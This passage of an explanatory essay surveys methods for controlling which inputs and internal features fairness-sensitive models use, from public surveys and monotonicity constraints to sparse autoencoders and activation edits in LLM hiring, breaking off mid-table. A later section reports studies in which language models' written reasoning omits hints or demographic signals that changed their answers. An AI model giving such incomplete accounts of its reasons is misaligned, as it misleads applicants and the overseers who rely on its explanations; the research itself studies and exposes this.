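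The Act bans police tools that predict reoffending only if they rely "solely" on profiling. It classes the others as high-risk and regulates them. A developer might try to escape the ban by adding one fact about past conduct to a hundred facts about a person's background. Courts will have to decide whether such a fact must influence the prediction, and they can hardly do that without knowing which features the model uses.

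## Can a model be confined to inputs that people accept?

The EU's credit rules already bar a few kinds of data from lending models. A developer could go further and give a model only the inputs people consider fair. The developer would first have to find out which inputs those are, and then make sure the model doesn't use them in ways people didn't anticipate.

### Asking people about inputs

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans about the use of the risk program COMPAS in bail decisions. Experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made up 196 of them, and the other 380 came from a sample that roughly matched the US population. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the program's questionnaire. The table shows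 the Mechanical Turk workers' answers. The larger sample ranked the information similarly but agreed less.

| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
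| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

The agreement score is 0 if people split evenly between "fair", "neutral" and "unfair", and 1 if they all give the same answer. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares who gave each answer,

agreement = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

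Most of the workers rejected five of the ten kinds of information, although none of the five is a protected characteristic such as race or sex. To learn why, the researchers also asked people to rate each kind of information on eight properties, using a scale of one to seven. The next table shows how the odds of someone calling the information fair changed with each extra point they gave it for a property.

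| Property | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the outcome | 1.29 |
| Somebody can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |

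Relevance mattered most by far. If someone had an even chance of calling an input fair, one more point for relevance would raise that chance to 71 percent, and two more would raise it to 86 percent.

A single formula based on the eight properties correctly predicted 87 to 88 percent of the fairness judgements. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people mostly reason alike but disagree about the facts, especially causes. For example, two people may both think that a judge should consider only what leads to crime, but disagree about whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood does. The researchers hope better evidence about causes could settle many such disputes.

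*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) reports a series of surveys of 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers. The surveys covered 56 inputs to six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance prices, loans and unemployment aid. An input's perceived relevance often predicted whether people judged it fair as well as all eight properties in the surveys did together. But people who think an input is fair may call it relevant for that reason. Albach therefore replaced "relevant" with "would increase the accuracy" of the decision and asked 585 new people. The predictions became somewhat worse for most kinds of decision, so some people had probably treated "relevant" as a synonym for "fair". In most cases, though, the belief that an input increases accuracy still predicted judgements better than all the other properties combined.

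A formula fitted to one kind of decision also predicted judgements about the others with about 80 percent accuracy, which supports the idea of shared reasoning. People still disagreed about particular inputs. Only 10 of the 56 had an agreement score above 0.5, and five of those were for loan decisions.

Albach's respondents were mostly white and mostly male. When the white respondents were excluded, the belief that an input causes the outcome became the best single predictor of judgements about hospital care. When the men were excluded, accuracy no longer stood out as a predictor of judgements about insurance. Accuracy can't be all that matters to the majority either, since most of Kiviat's respondents rejected the use of grocery purchases even though they knew these were predictive.

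Unfamiliar features would get low ratings in surveys that ask people which inputs are acceptable. People can only guess whether the hour of a loan application is relevant or whether it causes default, and researchers can't even ask them about a feature that has no name. A developer who allowed only widely accepted inputs would therefore exclude most nonintuitive ones, including some that predict well.

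### From single inputs to whole models

Models rarely have just one input, so a developer also needs to know whether people accept a combination. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define a model's process fairness as the share of people who accept every one of its inputs. If U is the set of people on a panel, F is the set of inputs and U_f is the set of people who accept input f, then

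process fairness(F) = |⋂ U_f| / |U|

where ⋂ picks out the people who belong to U_f for every f in F, and the bars count them.

The researchers asked each person whether each input was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it was fair even if it made the program more likely to wrongly label one group, such as African Americans, as high-risk. Each question has its own measure. The accuracy measure uses the second answer for inputs that raise accuracy and the first answer for the rest. The disparity measure uses the third answer for inputs that make one group more likely to be wrongly labeled and the first answer for the rest.

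Suppose a lender asks a panel of ten people about using repayment history, income and the hour of application as inputs. Everyone except person 1 accepts repayment history, and everyone except persons 2 and 3 accepts income. Only their opinions about the hour of application depend on the question asked.

| Question about the hour | Who accepts the hour | Who accepts all three inputs | Process fairness |
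|---|---|---|---|
| Is it fair? | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 | 30% |
| Is it fair if it adds accuracy? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 50% |
| Is it fair even if it widens disparities? | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 10 | 10% |

On the first question, 90 percent of the panel accept repayment history, 80 percent accept income and 60 percent accept the hour. Only 30 percent accept all three, because different people object to different inputs. If persons 4 to 7 had made all the objections, 60 percent would accept all three.

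This makes the measure very strict for large models. If 95 percent of people accept each input and objections to different inputs are unrelated, 21 percent accept a model with 30 inputs and fewer than 1 percent accept one with 100. Real objections overlap, so the figures would be higher, but someone who dislikes one minor input still counts the same as someone who rejects them all.

### What the restriction costs

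A developer can now look for the most accurate model whose process unfairness, which is one minus its process fairness, stays below some limit t:

choose F to maximise accuracy(F), subject to 1 − process fairness(F) ≤ t

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to confine a model to inputs that people accept, using records of Florida defendants whom COMPAS had assessed. The nine inputs were the defendant's age, sex, race, current charge and its seriousness, prior offences, and three kinds of juvenile offence. About 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged each input. Nine inputs can form 2⁹ = 512 sets, so the researchers could train a model on every set and compare the models.

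With no unfairness allowed, the best model used no inputs and was correct about 55 percent of the time. As the researchers loosened the limit, the first input added was the number of prior offences, which raised accuracy sharply. Details of the charge and juvenile felonies added little accuracy. At a limit of 0.55, the best set dropped some of these widely accepted inputs and added age, which many people rejected but which predicts reoffending well. Accuracy rose sharply again, then levelled off a little under 70 percent. The best model that at least half the panel fully accepted therefore did not use age.

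The researchers found a similar pattern in records of police stops in New York, where the model had to predict whether someone was carrying an illegal weapon. The 30 possible inputs formed more than a billion possible sets, too many to try. A faster method relies on each new input raising objections from fewer additional people as a set grows, because some of those who would object to it have already objected to another input. On smaller problems, where the researchers could check every set, this method came very close to the best answer.

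In both sets of records, models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers say this is because the widely accepted inputs carried little information about race, and they don't expect the same result everywhere. Having fewer inputs may also explain part of the result, since a model with no inputs treats everyone alike and so can't have different error rates for different groups.

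A developer can also put a price on unfairness instead of setting a limit. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, choose the inputs that maximise

accuracy − weight × unfairness

Suppose an input adds 0.02 to a model's AUC and 0.05 to its unfairness. If unfairness has a weight of 0.3, the input raises the model's overall score by 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 and stays in. If the weight is 1, the input lowers the score by 0.03 and is dropped. But Belitz and colleagues measure unfairness with statistics about groups and don't ask people which inputs they accept.

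More recent work has moved in the same direction. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and Yao, 2024) uses feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to assess whether a model's decision process is fair to different groups. A lender that used the email domain identically for men and women could presumably score well on such a measure, even if both groups found the practice absurd. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) still reports that few methods exist for making a model's process fair. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) compares 20 fairness measures. Only four concern the process, and three of those are the panel measures from 2018.

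### Whose acceptance counts?

Process fairness depends on who is on the panel. In the study of Florida defendants, very conservative workers rated the inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did, and the liberals lowered their ratings more when an input widened disparities. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found a similar split among 329 Americans asked about bail decisions. Left-leaning respondents generally rated every input lower, but people across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in much the same order. Two panels with different politics might therefore agree that age is worse than prior offences, but disagree about whether a model may use age.

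A large majority can also outvote the people an input harms. Suppose a lender asks 100 people about using postcodes, and ten of them belong to an ethnic group that lives mostly in one district. If only those ten object, postcodes score 90 percent, the same as repayment history did with the panel of ten.

The 2018 survey gives some reason to worry about this. The two properties connected with discrimination were not significantly related to people's judgements once the analysis controlled for the other six. Yet acceptance fell considerably when researchers told people that an input would widen disparities. People may care about such harm but not think of it, or not believe in it, unless someone mentions it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect. Participants judged a bail algorithm less fair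 when the researchers were explicit about injustice in bail decisions.

A developer should therefore tell a panel how each input affects different groups before asking for its verdict. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that personal experience of bail decisions affected people's ratings, and they recommend that oversight boards include people with different politics and experiences. The ten people in the postcode example could at least explain their objection to a board, instead of only being counted as ten votes in a survey.

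### Controlling how an input counts

Even if everyone accepts an input, a model may use it in a way that nobody would accept. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained models to predict whether American law students would pass the bar exam, using only their college grades and law school admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, a neural network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 above those with 3.5. If a law school used the network to choose applicants, it would reject some whom it would have admitted with lower grades.

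The network had 19,064 training examples, but few students had such unusual combinations of grades and scores, so it probably fitted noise in the data. Such a pattern could also be real, as in Wang and Gupta's hypothetical example of a large university that gives every student a 2.7, including the excellent ones.

They propose to rule out these patterns with a monotonicity constraint, which lets an input move the output in one direction only. If z is the constrained input and x stands for all the others, the model f must satisfy

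f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

A model can be constrained so that if two applicants differ only in their grades, the one with better grades never gets the lower score. Wang and Gupta use such constraints for two moral principles: not penalising good attributes, and favouring the less fortunate when other things are equal. A court could similarly require that fines never fall as speeding gets worse.

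The constraint is easy to enforce in an additive model, such as the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which has a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights. Wang and Gupta describe each curve by its height at 20 points and join the points with straight lines. The training program repeatedly adjusts the heights to fit the data better. If an adjustment makes a constrained curve dip, the program moves the heights to the nearest values that never fall. For example, heights of 2.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 3.0 become 2.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.0.

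Wang and Gupta compared additive models with and without constraints on new cases from three sets of records.

| Prediction | Constraint | Inputs | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Never penalise better grades or test scores | 2 | 94.89% correct | 94.97% correct |
| Credit card default | Never penalise earlier repayment | 2 | 81.55% correct | 81.60% correct |
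| Credit card default | Never penalise earlier repayment | 24 | 82.02% correct | 80.86% correct |
| Success of school funding requests | Favour poorer schools and projects that reach more pupils | 28 | AUC 0.746 | AUC 0.746 |

The constraints barely reduced performance in three of the four comparisons. In the credit data, the unconstrained model with two inputs predicted that people five or six months behind on their bills were less likely to default than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples involved people three or more months behind, so removing this pattern had little effect on the model's performance.

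Accuracy fell by more than a point in the model with 24 inputs. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance, because accuracy on the training data barely changed. But the drop amounts to about 70 of some 6,000 test cases, so the constraints may have slightly reduced accuracy. Wang and Gupta also expect constraints to lower measured accuracy when the records are biased. If past employers marked down older applicants, the predictions of a model that never penalises experience will differ from those employers' decisions.

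A rule about individuals does not guarantee equal results for groups. Suppose a college scores applicants by their school and hours of extracurricular activity, and gives poorer students five extra points.

| | Few hours | Many hours | Share with many hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 40 | 80 | 80% | 72 |
| Poorer students | 45 | 85 | 20% | 53 |

Poorer students do better than richer ones with the same hours, but their average is 19 points lower because fewer of them have time for activities. Wang and Gupta prove that, with non-negative scores, the richer group's average can be at most C times the poorer group's, where C depends on how much the groups differ in their other inputs. In this example C is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the guarantee is weak.

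Monotonicity constraints also require people to know which direction is right. Most people would agree that paying a bill earlier should never hurt an applicant, but nobody has a settled view on whether applying for a loan later in the day should help. The constraints cannot be applied to email domains, because these have no order.

### Curves that an expert can redraw

A constraint can keep a model from learning a dangerous pattern without making it learn the right one. In the pneumonia records, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because asthmatics got intensive care. A rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would raise its estimated effect only to zero, because asthma is still associated with lower mortality in the data. The model would then give asthma no weight, although doctors think it dangerous.

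In an additive model, an expert can look at the curve for asthma and change it by hand. As an invented example, suppose a patient without asthma has log-odds of death of −2.2, and an otherwise identical patient has asthma.

| Effect of asthma | Log-odds of death | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the records: −0.4 | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| With the constraint: 0 | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| A doctor's estimate: +0.5 | −1.7 | 15.4% |

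Because the model adds up its curves, this edit changes predictions only for asthmatics. A similar edit to a neural network could have hidden effects elsewhere. Removing asthma as an input and retraining the model would be riskier, because part of the pattern might shift to related inputs, such as chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to notice.

The doctor's estimate is difficult to check. The edited model will look less accurate on the old records, and the hospital can't find out what would have happened without intensive care unless it withholds that care. The hospital therefore has to rely on the doctor's knowledge of the disease.

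Experts can also edit out something true. Among cancer patients, Caruana and colleagues' model gave the youngest the highest risk. An editor sure that risk rises with age might have flattened that pattern before anyone considered that childhood cancers could explain it. A monotonicity constraint on age would have removed the pattern without anyone seeing it. Editing also takes time. A doctor can study 46 curves and ten charts of paired inputs, but could hardly study thousands.

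### Dropped inputs can come back

A developer can leave out an input that people reject, but the remaining inputs may still reveal it. DeDeo compares these revealing inputs to euphemisms. Which side of the railway tracks someone lives on is an innocuous fact, but people who speak of "the wrong side of the tracks" are thinking of who lives there.

No single input needs to reveal much. Suppose a lender removes applicants' sex from its data, but each of several remaining inputs, such as occupation or type of car, indicates an applicant's sex correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated and a model goes with the majority, it will be right this often:

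- with three such inputs: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%
- with eleven such inputs: about 92%

In practice the errors would overlap, so the model would need more inputs to do as well. But a panel that judges the inputs one at a time might accept all eleven and unknowingly let the model reconstruct the one it had rejected. The disparity question could reveal some of this, but only if the developer tests the inputs together. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether each input widened disparities by itself.

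DeDeo proposes keeping the data but altering the predictions to remove their correlation with the protected characteristic, while losing as little accuracy as possible. He considers this at best a short-term solution, because people would still not know why the model's inputs predict the outcome. Another method changes the training data instead. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used it on the Florida records and kept race as an input. The model's weight on race shrank from 0.177 to −0.036, and its accuracy went from 67.1 to 67.6 percent. Even with a small weight on race, a model's other inputs may still act as proxies for it.

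To apply either method, the developer needs to know people's race or sex, which many people would rather keep out of the process. Leaving out such information can make a model less accurate and less fair. For example, if a hospital uses the number of past doctor's visits to predict who is seriously ill, and poorer patients see a doctor less often, a model that leaves out income could underestimate how ill those patients are.

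| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Richer patients | 6 visits | 3 visits |
| Poorer patients | 3 visits | 1 visit |

The hospital can't tell a seriously ill poorer patient from a healthy richer one by visits alone. Treating only people with six visits misses every seriously ill poorer patient, while treating everyone with at least three wastes care on healthy richer patients. If the hospital also uses income, it makes no mistakes. UCLA Anderson Review describes a general result of this kind. When medical records alone would lead to "group-balanced" errors, leaving out patients' income group always makes the results worse, however much weight one gives to accuracy or fairness. When the errors would be skewed towards one group, whether leaving it out makes the results worse depends on that weight. A panel that rejected income as a reason to give or refuse care might change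 its mind after seeing the table.

All these methods work best with inputs that people can name and put in order. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that monotonicity constraints do not directly apply to photographs or voice signals, and surveys help little with them either. Most patients would presumably let a diagnostic program examine their X-rays, but they may still object to a feature that the program forms from them. The networks of Gichoya and colleagues, for example, could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray.

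## Can features inside a neural network be identified and removed?

Developers have to work on the network itself to control the features it forms from images or text. They can make it base its decisions on concepts people have chosen, penalise it during training for relying on the wrong parts of an input, or search for unwanted features after training and switch them off.

### Deciding only through named concepts

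A concept bottleneck model makes each decision in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

In a two-stage model, the first stage turns an input, such as an X-ray, into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "enlarged heart" and "fluid around the lungs". The second stage predicts the outcome from these scores alone, so a feature that people haven't named should have no influence. A doctor can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the diagnosis changes.

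In practice, other information also reaches the second stage, because the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no. Suppose the model gives enlarged hearts a score of 0.91 in scans from one hospital and 0.97 in scans from another. Both scores mean yes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, which improves its predictions if one hospital has sicker patients. Researchers call this leakage. A score for an enlarged heart could carry information about a patient's race in the same way.

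*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing each score with the true answer it stands for:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ, y) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y, and I is how much that uncertainty falls when we know the score ĉᵢ or the true answer cᵢ. If knowing whether the heart is really enlarged removes 20 percent of the uncertainty about a diagnosis, and knowing the model's score removes 30 percent, the leakage is 0.10.

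*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this measure for four designs, each trained once. A standard concept bottleneck model had an average leakage of 0.05, and two more elaborate designs had about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. A regulator who relied only on this score would therefore prefer a model with no working bottleneck.

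*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, making them meaningless, and retrained each model. A model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. Their new design showed no sign of leakage, but an established one leaked strongly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such leakage. If a network's internal description of images already separates the classes, scores on enough random, meaningless "concepts" will almost always preserve the separation. A long list of sensible concept names therefore doesn't prove that a model uses what those names mean to decide.

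*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding every score to yes or no, which leaves much less room for leakage. The model may then be less accurate if the list omits something important. Some designs deliberately give the second stage a side channel to the image, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that closing it can make predictions substantially worse. The lost accuracy would have come from information that nobody had named. A hospital might reasonably keep the side channel, but a court that must decide on listed legal factors could not.

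### Penalising the wrong evidence

People who can't list all the right concepts may still recognise the wrong evidence. The computer scientists Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark parts of the training examples as irrelevant. They then trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ × Σ ( Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

along with a standard term that keeps the network's weights small. Aₙd is 1 if part d of example n is marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the network's output, the probabilities ŷₙₖ of the possible answers, would respond to a small change in that part. λ sets the size of the penalty.

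One test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant got about 96 percent of the test images right, as did one trained on digits without squares.

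A developer could use the same penalty to stop the wolf classifier from relying on snow, since anyone can mark the snow in an image. The penalty would be much less useful for stopping a model from detecting race in X-rays, because the signal isn't confined to any region that a radiologist could mark. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such marks are hard to specify when people can't interpret individual pixels.

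They also propose a method that needs no marks. They train one network, train another with a penalty on whatever the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares. A lender could use this method to find out whether it needs a strange feature, such as the hour of application.

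### Labelling features and switching them off

Each layer of a network represents an input as a long list of numbers. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely mean anything to people. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the layer's activity, each v is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most inputs. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part of the activity that the features don't capture. Training keeps both ε and the total strength of the features small. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to label it. They can switch the feature off by setting its f to zero.

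In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to remove gender cues from a classifier of occupations. They trained the classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They found 67 features that contributed to its decisions. After reading examples for each one, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the occupation, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They switched those 55 off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

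| Classifier | Correct about occupation | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Answers that revealed nothing about gender would match the person's gender 50 percent of the time, so the edit removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. The researchers needed no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors, which helps because an employer with skewed records may have no balanced data to train on. When they tried the same approach with neurons, they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

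Deleting words that reveal gender would be simpler but less thorough. *Bias in Bios* (2019), the study that assembled the biographies, found that other words still acted as proxies for gender after first names, pronouns and titles were deleted. Newer methods also reproduce the result of Marks and colleagues. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports about the same accuracy as theirs, and slightly higher in some cases.

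### Features that nobody can label

The experiment was a favourable case because the model was small, 67 features are few enough for people to read, and gender is a familiar concept. According to *DECODE* (2026), autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, and some labels misdescribe what the feature responds to. An autoencoder may also split one topic arbitrarily between two features. Each half looks sensible alone, so checking features one at a time won't reveal the problem.

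Many features may have no good label. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined 141 features from a model that predicts the structure of molecules. The test for each feature was to pick out the one excerpt among five that didn't activate it, which guessing would do 20 percent of the time. Only 61 features passed under a lenient standard, which required a score reliably above chance. The other 80 might be real patterns in molecules that no chemist has described or by-products of the autoencoder, and the test can't distinguish between these. The sample covered features of low to moderate frequency, so the share that pass could be different among the rest.

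*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared the features of image models with concepts that people had labelled. It found that enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features can make them respond less reliably to the concepts they seem to represent, and that medium-sized dictionaries worked best.

The remainder ε(x) is also a problem for anyone who wants to keep only what people have approved. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, it accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the network's activity. When they deleted the remainder from the network's main pathway in a test of grammar, performance collapsed. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) captured more of it with autoencoders trained for particular subjects, but not all of it. A developer can remove the features that people reject, but can't yet run a model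 on only the features that people have approved.

Developers can test a feature even if they can't label it, by switching it off and measuring how accuracy and the results for each group change. If nothing gets worse, they have no reason to keep it. If accuracy falls, they at least know how much they would lose by refusing to use a feature that nobody understands.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

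Developers who already know which feature they want to remove don't need a dictionary of features. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models real CVs and changed only the names or other signs of race and gender. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings.

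With short, simple prompts, the models treated Black and white applicants, and men and women, almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants and women. For Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking three commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

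To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks recorded the models' internal activity on invented cases in which the person's race or gender varied. The difference between the two groups' average activity, after some rescaling, gave a direction u for each characteristic. The midpoint between the two groups along that direction is b. While the model read a CV, the researchers changed its activity v at every layer to

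v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and the sum covers race and gender. Suppose men's CVs average 1 along the gender direction and women's average 3, so that b is 2. The edit moves a CV at 2.7 down to 2 and a CV at 0.8 up to 2. Every CV ends up at the same point along that direction, and the rest of the activity stays as it was.

The edit cut the gaps in four openly available models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It barely changed Mistral Small's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent, but it lowered the smallest model's score from 73.2 to 69.5. The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group, either at a historically Black college or at a mostly white university. Since the race direction came from unrelated invented cases, this suggests that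 the models had inferred race from the college and that the edit removed this inference as well as the obvious cues.

This is stronger evidence than the experiment with nurses and professors, because the models were much larger and the CVs were real. But the method requires somebody to suspect a feature first and collect examples with and without it, as Karvonen and Marks did for two races and two genders. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

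### Do written reasons settle the matter?

In the hiring experiment, an employer would not have discovered that the models were using race or gender by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning in the conditions where the gaps were significant and found no mention of either. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned the signal.

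Chen and colleagues measured such omissions more directly in a 2025 experiment, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switched to C, the hint had influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

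Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer before (35.5 percent) and most likely to acknowledge one from a stolen answer key (79.4 percent).

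These figures depend heavily on the method. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. So nobody can give a single rate at which models disclose their reasons, but in both studies the models often left out something that had changed their answer.

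An applicant would usually see only a model's final answer. By a rough keyword count, only 28.6 percent of final answers mentioned the hint, compared with about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the notes mentioned it and none of the final answers did. Regulation B requires a lender to give the real reason for a refusal, and a lender that copied such an answer into a refusal notice could easily give the wrong one.

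In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated influences on decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They had one language model read a few applications and suggest features that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and the researchers gave both to the model under test. A feature counted as an unstated influence if it pushed decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

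When a sentence about the applicant's religion was added to loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. It treated the same level of debt as disqualifying in one version of an application and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the other. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 points, usually without saying so. The other six models cited Spanish too often for it to count as an unstated influence. Most of the unstated influences in hiring were small, between 3 and 5 points, but a company that screens thousands of applicants would apply them to everyone.

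This kind of audit works on commercial models because it needs only their answers. But another language model has to suggest each feature in words, so the audit can't find a feature that this second model doesn't name.

Other studies suggest that a model's written reasoning may not produce its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when the same model gave opposite answers to a question, its written reasoning was nearly as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often kept writing out reasoning after they had internally settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the problem with ordinary questions, without planted hints.

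Written reasons still have some value. Karvonen and Marks suggest that they may be more faithful on problems a model can't solve without working through the steps, whereas a plausible reason for rejecting a CV is easy to think of. If a model writes that it held someone's religion against them, an investigator has a good lead. The investigator learns very little when the model doesn't mention religion, and should then change the religion and run the case again.

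### Teaching people what the model has learned

Researchers can try to make an unfamiliar feature familiar instead of removing it. The best evidence that this is possible comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its internal features match ideas that chess players already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for features that don't match ideas players already had.

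They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. For each concept, they searched for the simplest direction v in the network's activity that separates the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. The inequality requires the chosen line to have at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. The researchers reversed it for some concepts, which AlphaZero seemed to avoid.

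Most of the directions the researchers found, each representing a concept, were of no use for teaching. To filter them, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving a given concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. Positions from human games could account for 27.1 percent of the remainder as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could, so the researchers dropped those too, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

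Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
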